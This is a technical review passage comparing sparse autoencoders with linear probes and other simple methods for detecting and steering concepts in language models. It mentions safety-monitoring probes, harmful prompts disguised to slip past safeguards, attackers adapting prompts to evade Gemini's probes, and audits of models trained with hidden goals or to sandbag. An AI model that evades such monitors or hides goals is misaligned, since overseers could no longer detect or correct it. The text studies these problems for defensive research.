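The team used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and read the residual stream at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. It took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model would refuse it, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

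To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. It also turned some alarming text into harmless requests by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in it. A classifier that reacted only to alarming vocabulary would misclassify these harmless requests.

The out-of-distribution set used other sources, including a different collection of harmful requests and a set of prompts that only look toxic. It also used disguises and innocuous instructions that did not appear in training. Where the disguises varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

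A prompt has many tokens, but the classifier must give it one score. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt generally worked best, but using only the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. The model seems to gather the information it needs about the request there. The team chose the $k$ latents either by taking those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts or by fitting a regression with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results.

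The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The dense probe wins where it should have lost

| Classifier | Prompts like the training set | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data | About 0.999 |
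| One latent | Much worse, and unable to fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best latent came close in some cases |
| A few latents, with $k$ from 2 to 50 | Near-perfect once $k$ is large enough | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Almost as good as the dense probe | Lower by 0.048, or by 0.039 with a finetuned SAE |

The sparse probes did well on familiar data and worse on new data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted for good SAEs. In their summary, they report that a sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set. In their detailed results, five or more latents close most of the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remains. Sparse probes of either size did worse than the dense probe on new kinds of prompt.

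The team first suspected that its training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. It had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, which included no activations from the model's own replies. It therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and, separately, finetuned the old ones by training them a little further on that data. Both changes helped by about the same amount, and the team used finetuned SAEs for its main results because they were the quickest to make. Finetuning closed only about half the gap to dense probes. Even adding the harmful requests from the probing experiment to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

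The last row of the table tests something other than sparsity. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of the decoder's columns $d_i$, so a linear probe on it computes

$$w \cdot \hat h + b = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i + \text{a constant}.$$

A probe on the SAE's latents can use every active latent. If it still does worse than a probe on the activation $h$, the SAE's reconstruction error probably contains useful information.

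The probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.0018 lower than the dense probe on familiar test prompts, presumably in AUROC, but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution prompts, a drop about 27 times as large. On the latter, the dense probe ranked about one in a thousand pairs wrongly, and the probe on the reconstruction about one in twenty. With the finetuned SAE, the drop was slightly larger on familiar prompts (0.0024) and slightly smaller on out-of-distribution prompts (0.039).

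The toy SAE from the start of this account shows how a good reconstruction can lose the information someone needs. It reconstructed the vector $h = (1, 2, 2)$ as $(1.32, 1.76, 2)$, which keeps about 98% of the squared length. But the projection onto the direction $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ is $-0.4$ for $h$ and 0 for the reconstruction, so a property that lay along that direction would be lost.

### Four possible reasons

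Smith and colleagues list four things that could have gone wrong, and guess that the truth is a mixture:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts at all, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe.
- It may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the component concepts badly.
- The SAE may lack some of the directions entirely, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
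- The SAE may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

If the second or third is the main cause of the failure, better training might fix it. The first would be a more basic problem, because people who monitor models want to detect things like harmful intent. The dense probe generalised well, and the team points out that this is surprising if "harmful" is a fuzzy label that depends on the values of whoever applies it, as one might argue in the SAE's defence.

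The reconstruction test partly supports the third explanation, since it shows that the reconstruction lost information. That loss can't explain the whole failure, because probes on single latents also did badly on familiar prompts, where the reconstruction lost almost nothing.

The fourth explanation exposes a weakness in the original bet. Suppose twenty cues separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well in training, and four of them point the wrong way on new data. A probe that adds up all twenty still gets sixteen votes against four. A probe that uses one cue, chosen at random, has a 20% chance of having picked a bad one. With five cues, the chance that most of them are bad is

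$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{16}{2} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{16}{1}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{496}{15504} \approx 0.03.$$

In this made-up case, the dense probe is the safest of the three because no small group of cues can cause it to fail. A sparse probe would do better only if something made it favour the good cues, and the training labels can't do that when every cue fits them equally well. The team had assumed that interpretable latents would do it. By the time they published, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

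Sam Marks, who had worked on sparse feature circuits, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs. He thought that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, a sparse probe on those parts might generalise no better than a dense one. He would have accepted an experiment in which people read the latents and decided which ones the probe could use.

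Marks is right about the sparse probes, and the voting example illustrates his point. His objection doesn't cover the reconstruction test, though, which required no sparsity and still found a loss. Nanda also replied that he would have been content with SAEs that were slightly worse than probes. But the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor.

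### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team in one unplanned way, by revealing flaws in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences in format, such as prompts ending in brackets, before running the main comparison.

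A dense probe would not have exposed the flaw this way, because its direction comes without a label or a list of parts. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the flaw using linear probing alone, unless they had read through the data themselves. They also acknowledge that the repair slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. Without that cleaning, the probe would probably have learned the spurious cues and generalised less well.

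This is a real success, but a simpler method might have worked too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results by looking at the pretraining text that most activated a linear probe. The discovery was also about the dataset, and the language model was almost incidental. The team notes that one could use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to check data intended for a model without SAEs.

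### How good are linear probes?

The team also concluded that linear probes are "really good and cheap and perform great". The probes' AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data seems to support this. Later work has confirmed that probes take little compute, but has also shown that their scores depend heavily on the data.

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on similar public datasets and got more than 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources. On HarmBench, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and about 30%, depending on the model and the training set. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with harmless content in the same grammatical form, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these as malicious because they had learned how harmful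 requests tend to be phrased.

The two studies are easier to reconcile once their training data and measures are compared. The DeepMind team trained on disguised harmful requests and alarming but innocuous ones, and removed the formatting differences it knew about. Wang and colleagues show how probes can fail without those precautions. AUROC depends only on how prompts are ranked, so it stays the same if a new kind of prompt lowers every score equally, but accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, and the same shift could make a probe miss nearly every harmful prompt.

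The sparse probes had the same carefully prepared data and still did worse. But one near-perfect score on such data is a poor guide to how a probe will do in a real product.

Google DeepMind built probes to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One reason is that they averaged scores across tokens. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document score 5 and all the others score $-1$, the average is about $-0.99$ and the document passes as harmless. A probe that takes the highest score would flag it. The team's better designs used variations on taking the highest score, after first passing the input through a small nonlinear network, so they were no longer simple linear probes.

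Its best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts. The work still informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The decision to take probes seriously has therefore proved useful in practice, though it took much more engineering than the March 2025 results seemed to require.

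### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", by which they meant work on understanding and improving SAEs rather than using them. They added that SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". They said that they did not consider SAEs useless or think everyone should stop working on them, and that they might return to the subject if someone made progress on its core problems.

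The team thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so. Much of the field's investment had made sense only in the hope that they would. A tool that is sometimes handy for exploration deserves less of a field's effort than one that makes every other interpretability task easier. The team therefore speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but it did not estimate how large the investment was or should have been.

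Smith and colleagues called the results of the probing experiment "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited outside research in which SAEs had failed at other kinds of probing, at steering (in AxBench) and at making models forget things. In the exchange that Marks copied to the forum, Nanda gave two further reasons. SAEs had a growing list of known flaws, and their few successes against baselines either seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

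This makes the decision harder to dismiss as an overreaction to one experiment. However, two of the negative results were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda of the DeepMind team also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

The team recommended that researchers who still wanted to work on SAEs spend much less effort on improving reconstruction and sparsity scores, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. The team had itself spent much of the previous year trying to improve those scores.

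### A year of better scores

An SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs activations more accurately, so researchers compare designs by plotting error against sparsity. The best achievable combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and a new design is a Pareto improvement if it gets below the old curve. In its April 2024 update, the Google DeepMind team told readers to expect a new design that seemed to be "a moderate Pareto-improvement".

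In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed much faster if it had measured SAEs on practical tasks. The team had taken up SAEs hoping to get an interpretable account of any activation. Members felt that six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, they had learned little about whether that hope was realistic. They had shown that SAEs still worked on very large models and had found designs with lower error. But zero error, though ideal, was unrealistic, and nobody knew how to tell what an SAE with a given error could be used for.

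Nanda was blunter in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he called the measures "pretty mediocre metrics". He said they were attractive because each was a number the team could try to improve. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post from March 2025, had already warned that reconstruction loss might be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

The harmful-intent study gives this criticism some support. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction was an almost perfect substitute for the original activations. What the reconstruction missed mattered only when the prompts changed. A researcher who kept lowering the average error would have had no particular reason to recover that part first.

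The self-criticism is perhaps a little too sweeping. The April 2024 update had already compared SAE steering with existing steering vectors, so the team had tried at least one practical test with a baseline, though it didn't organise its research around such tests until later.

### The hammer and the streetlight

The study is evidence that researchers put too much effort into SAEs, at least for detecting concepts they could already name. It is much weaker evidence about whether convenient tools led them to do so, because this team hardly depended on the public ones.

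Smith and colleagues do admit to a related fault: "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". This means choosing problems to suit a favourite technique, whereas the streetlight effect means searching somewhere because it is easy to search there. The two faults can look the same from outside, since both produce many papers about one method, but they need different remedies. More software for other models and sites would help researchers who study whatever is easiest to study, but not a team that already had all the software it wanted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* the team also admitted a bias towards "fancy" techniques, which is almost the opposite of choosing what is convenient.

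The streetlight parable fits the team's choice of measurements much better, as it fitted the doctors who watched heart rhythm instead of survival. In 2024, the DeepMind team could compute reconstruction error and sparsity for any SAE within minutes of training it. To find out whether the SAE was useful, the team had to design a task, collect data and build a fair baseline. It improved the two measures that were easy to compute.

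Ready-made SAEs may still have had a small influence on the study. The experiment used layer 20, one of only three layers for which the first Gemma Scope covered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, so the team already had SAEs to start from. The team said it chose that layer because probes were most reliable there. That is a good reason, and the choice also gave the linear probe its best chance, which a fair test of SAEs required.

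## Other comparisons with simple methods, and the defence of sparse autoencoders

Harmful intent is only one concept, and Gemma Scope might have represented it badly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same hope on 113 sets of labelled texts instead of one.

### Probing with too little data, or bad data

Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team took activations from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, on the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The team compared them with five ordinary classifiers, from logistic regression to small neural networks, that used the residual stream activations directly.

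With so many SAEs to choose from, a few will beat the ordinary methods on any given test by luck. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. It compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

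That was not very surprising, because the team had hoped that SAEs would help mainly when labels were scarce or unreliable. It varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting.

They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent detected the English words rather than the concept its label suggested.

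The comparison slightly favours ordinary probes because it uses layer 20, where they did best. A concept might correspond to a few latents at layer 12 and to none at layer 20. A dense probe can still detect such a concept at layer 20 by combining many weak cues, but a probe on 16 latents can't. Choosing the layer separately for each method would be fairer and might narrow the gap, though it seems unlikely to produce an advantage big enough to justify training an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly, which is close to Marks's point about harmful intent.

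### How a better baseline changed the result

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, not just the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. Anthropic had given its own baseline the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because single coordinates mostly mean nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe that learns which tokens to read:

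$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot h_s}}.$$

The vector $v$ detects the property, and $q$ sets how much each token counts. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 3 at one token and 0 at nine others, the first token gets about 69% of the weight. Adding this probe to the baselines cut the SAEs' share of wins to 8.7%.

The team got a similar result when it looked for mistakes in datasets. One SAE latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of those labels looked wrong, and a vote among three large language models rejected 25% of a sample. But the team then found that plain logistic regression flagged the same kind of error, so the result didn't show an advantage for SAEs.

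However, on the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A likely reason is that logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels, whereas the SAE had learned its latents without labels.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

Potts's benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested steering as well as detection. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so the SAEs supposedly had a latent for every concept. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each example cost less than 0.006 cents, so the full set cost under five dollars.

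The simplest method that used them was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Detection and steering use the same $w$. The benchmark also included linear probes, prompting, LoRA (a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights) and the team's own ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks at once.

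For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, give some examples. They steered a model towards alcohol and asked it for the French for "good evening". It answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which earned 1, 2 and 2 and so 1.5 overall. A model steered towards China, asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing and got nothing.

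The averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
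| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, linear probes and ReFT-r1 tied for first place at detection, and prompting was easily the best at steering. Linear probes were worse than SAEs at steering, so they do not beat SAEs in general.

The two SAE rows matter most for the defence. Choosing the latent by using the training examples, instead of trusting its label, closed about 90% of the gap to the best detector. So the SAEs often had a suitable latent, but Neuronpedia's labels pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. However, counting words did almost as well as the well-chosen latents, which suggests that the machine-written examples were fairly easy to tell apart. Using the training examples to choose latents also did not improve steering.

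### What the 2026 reply changed

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that people attach to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each latent in two Gemma Scope SAEs for the 9B model, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

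On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA. AxBench reported 0.59 for LoRA and 0.17 for SAEs on the 9B model, so the improvement on those forums is roughly three- to fourfold. That puts SAEs well ahead of difference in means (0.24) but still far behind prompting (1.07), which did even better with the new labels. The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", is true only if prompting isn't one of them. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a slightly unfair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow prompts, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants to control a model.

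Some of the gain comes from an easier test. AxBench measured how well SAEs steer towards concepts sampled from a long list, while the reply used the concepts that some latent matches best. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier for every method. The LoRA figure comes from the old concepts, so a LoRA trained on the new ones might again score higher than the SAEs.

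Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, while they tuned it for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, so the difference in tuning was probably smaller than the reply suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope.

The reply establishes that some latents steer much better than AxBench's average suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen needed a large labelled dataset to find them, and the point of an SAE was supposed to be that it doesn't need labels.

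### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder version of Sharkey and his colleagues' 2022 test, which used synthetic activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 together to make each activation. In the more realistic version, the most common directions were active up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

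An SAE can reconstruct that well and recover so little because the common directions do most of the work. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the commonest fraction $q$ of the directions accounts for about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activity. For $q = 0.09$ that is 59%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the common directions and missed the rest, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch a rare and dangerous behaviour this way.

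More realistic data might not be harder, although Korznikov and colleagues think it would be. If $k$ random directions are active in $d$ dimensions, the interference with any one of them is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times a typical activation, or 0.45 in this setup. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and perhaps 100 active latents, it would be 0.21. The Top-k SAE also recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so the failure is limited to particular designs and kinds of data.

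Their other experiment used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared normal SAEs with versions in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions did surprisingly well, scoring 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 for how accurately a language model could describe their latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

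However, the closest matches came mostly from a version whose directions were only partly random. They could move during training as long as their cosine with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit vector, so its cosine with a real concept could reach 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. With fully frozen directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another.

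The exception is detection with a single latent, where an SAE with completely frozen directions could match a trained one at 0.70. The test picks the best latent for each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, and with that many candidates some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present all these results as a criticism of the usual measures, not a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, but many claims that SAEs work had relied on those measures.

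### Concepts that nobody has named

AxBench and the 113 probing tasks tested concepts that somebody had already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) think this explains the SAEs' poor results. Their paper, *Position*, is the published version of the argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so an SAE was always likely to do worse at detection. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody has thought of.

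Their best example is a study of what makes people click on headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or asking a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It also did better than a version that selected directly from the original representations without an SAE.

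Those are proper baselines for a discovery task, though Movva and Peng ran the study themselves, and it is about headlines rather than how a language model works. The other main example from Peng and colleagues does concern a language model. Anthropic's researchers had a model write a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. This is a good result, but the latent came from a transcoder rather than a sparse autoencoder, and Peng and colleagues mention no attempt to find the same thing with another method.

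Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents are acceptable for discovery, because a researcher can check each suggestion afterwards. This checking matters because, in AxBench, SAE latents detected concepts with an AUROC of only 0.695, even though the concepts were the names that Neuronpedia had given to those same latents. Anyone who explores a model by reading those names will therefore follow many false leads.

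The distinction explains why probes beat SAEs at detection, but SAEs should still be compared with other methods at exploration, which has baselines too. Logistic regression also found the errors in CoLA, although only after the team had used an SAE to learn where to look. The best-known discovery made with Gemma Scope, the latents for familiar and unfamiliar names, came from a search that started with labels.

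An audit for hidden goals would be a stricter test. Someone trains a model to pursue an undisclosed aim, and investigators have to work out what it is without a label to start from. Marks and colleagues took this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) extends it to models that deliberately underperform. Peng and colleagues suggest auditing as a use for SAEs, but neither of their main examples is an audit.

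A team that succeeds with an SAE shows that SAEs can help. To show that they help more than questioning the model or reading its training data, a study must compare many teams that have SAEs with many similar teams that don't. Suppose 80% of teams with SAEs and 50% of teams without them would find the goal. The study would need about 36 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories could run a study that large, and a handful of audits can't show whether SAEs help more than the other methods.

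### A cheaper way to look without labels

Independent component analysis (ICA) also finds directions without labels, and it takes much less compute than training an SAE. ICA first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes until the values along each one look as little like a bell curve as possible.

The reason for avoiding bell curves is that a rare concept produces values near zero with occasional spikes, while a mixture of many concepts tends towards a bell curve. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis. It is zero for a bell curve and

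$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

for a switch that is on with probability $p$. At $p = 0.01$ that comes to 95. The average of 100 independent switches of this kind scores only 0.95, so a search for extreme scores tends to pick out single switches.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied a version of this to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and a small Qwen model. They used a million activations per layer, whereas each Gemma Scope SAE used at least four billion. ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts from a few directions. It was better at disrupting one concept without affecting others when the intervention changed a small or medium number of directions.

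The draw between ICA and SAEs at detection from a few directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because frozen random directions did as well as a trained SAE on a similar test. ICA had far fewer directions that could succeed by chance, though, because it finds at most as many as the space has dimensions. That limit is also its main weakness, since ICA must miss most concepts if models store many more of them than they have dimensions. Liu and Han's recommendation to use ICA for a first look and SAEs for finer detail seems sensible.

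ICA is also the clearest case of a method that researchers undervalued for practical reasons. Cunningham's team tried it in 2023 and found that SAE latents scored higher, but Liu and Han point out that this baseline used standard, unoptimised code. In their own trial on GPT-2 small, the ordinary procedure gave a usable result for 2 of 12 layers and their improved one for 10, partly because they accepted results in which a few directions had not converged. They also attribute ICA's neglect to a lack of software for browsing and labelling what it finds.

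Missing tools can't explain why researchers undervalued the other simple methods, since difference in means takes a few lines of code and prompting takes none. Researchers overlooked these methods because they published SAE results without a baseline, as with Golden Gate Claude, or with a poor one, as in Anthropic's probing study. The software had a smaller influence, mostly on exploration. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Neuronpedia already offered labels for SAE latents, while anyone interpreting a logistic regression had to collect the examples themselves.

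Critics of SAEs also relied on the convenient models. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs, to reduce the training they had to do, and went no larger than Gemma 2 9B because nobody had published a list of concepts for the 27B model. Much of the evidence against SAEs therefore comes from the same few Gemma models as the evidence for them.

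## Questions about computation that the tools made awkward

An SAE on the residual stream describes a model's state at one point but not how the model reached it. The toolmakers knew this. Bloom, Conmy and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review which points out that SAEs and related methods decompose activations, "but not the mechanisms themselves". It adds that researchers had paid little attention to how a model's weights produce the structure they were finding. This lack of attention supports the streetlight charge if researchers could have done better and chose not to, but much less if the questions are hard with any tool.

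### Why one token attends to another

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Some attention heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" and copy the name forward. A good explanation has to cover why they attend to "Sally" and not to "visiting".

Let $h_q$ be the residual-stream vector at the current position and $h_k$ the vector at an earlier one. The head multiplies $h_q$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and $h_k$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, both of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The attention score is their scaled inner product:

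$$s = \frac{(W_Q h_q)\cdot(W_K h_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = h_q^{T} M\, h_k, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^{T}W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

(Most current models also make $M$ depend on the distance between the two positions.) An SAE describes one vector at a time, but this score is a product of two. To bring in the SAE, write each vector as a sum of latent directions $d_i$, with activations $z_i$ at the current position and $z'_j$ at the earlier one:

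$$s \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, \big(d_i^{T} M\, d_j\big),$$

plus terms for the SAE's biases and errors. If a latent for "a name comes next" has an activation of 2, a latent for "name of an aunt" has an activation of 3, and their entry in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

The entries in brackets depend only on the weights, so a researcher could tabulate them once for each head. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the table has

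$$16{,}384^2 = 268{,}435{,}456$$

entries, about 268 million. Computing them is easy, and at four bytes each they take up roughly a gigabyte. Reading them is the problem. At one pair a second, a single head would take eight and a half years. Each pair also needs two labels and a judgement about whether the combination makes sense, and the standard dashboards show one latent at a time.

The job is much smaller for a single prompt. If about 100 latents are active at each position, two positions give 10,000 pairs, and a researcher can sort them by size and read the largest. An ordinary SAE is therefore enough to explain why a head attends from one position to another in that prompt, but not to describe everything the head does.

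People did try the larger job with convenient tools. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong post, combines Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAE for layer 12 with the attention heads of layer 13, using Neuronpedia's ready-made labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the full table for each head and turns each row into attention weights. It then looks for latents that attend mostly to a few others or receive a lot of attention. This simulation treats each latent as a separate token that competes with all the others. In real text, tokens compete, and each has many active latents, so the simulated weights are at best a rough guide.

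### What attention delivers

Another approach was to train SAEs on attention layer outputs rather than the residual stream. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained SAEs on it. They judged about 80% of the latents they sampled in GPT-2 small to be interpretable, and 66% in the one layer of Gemma 2B they tested.

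Each stretch of the joined vector belongs to one head, so the team could tell which heads contributed to each latent. They went through all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They also revised the account of a widely studied circuit, which the model uses to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The latents suggested that the circuit tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", rather than the positions of the names, as researchers had thought.

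This discovery came from a neglected site, yet few people seem to have used the attention SAEs released soon afterward with the first Gemma Scope. One reason may be that these SAEs only partly explain attention. Kissane and colleagues could trace a latent back to the tokens that supplied its information, but only by holding the attention pattern fixed. Their method therefore shows what information a head moved from "Sally", but not why the head attended to that token.

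A deeper obstacle is attention superposition, in which one interaction between tokens may be spread over several heads, each of which also takes part in other interactions. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's team had made this problem a priority and tried several ideas. So a well-funded laboratory that didn't need public tools had also found it difficult.

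*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of tiny heads, trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each tiny head reads one direction and writes one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 original heads in a layer, with 64 active at any token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, with 128 active. About a quarter of the learned heads did work that the original model spread over several heads.

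Their best example is arithmetic. When Llama reads "36+62=", three tiny heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so no latent for "36" is necessary. Someone who searched a dictionary for that latent might have concluded that the model did not represent the number at that position.

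However, the replacement has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer. The tiny heads were also no easier to interpret than SAE latents. In 24 comparisons by layer, He and colleagues report 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 draws for the heads. But the heads capture the interaction between positions, which an SAE on either position does not.

### The aunt's name

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) returned to the sum over pairs of latents and listed the pairs that contributed most to particular attention scores. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

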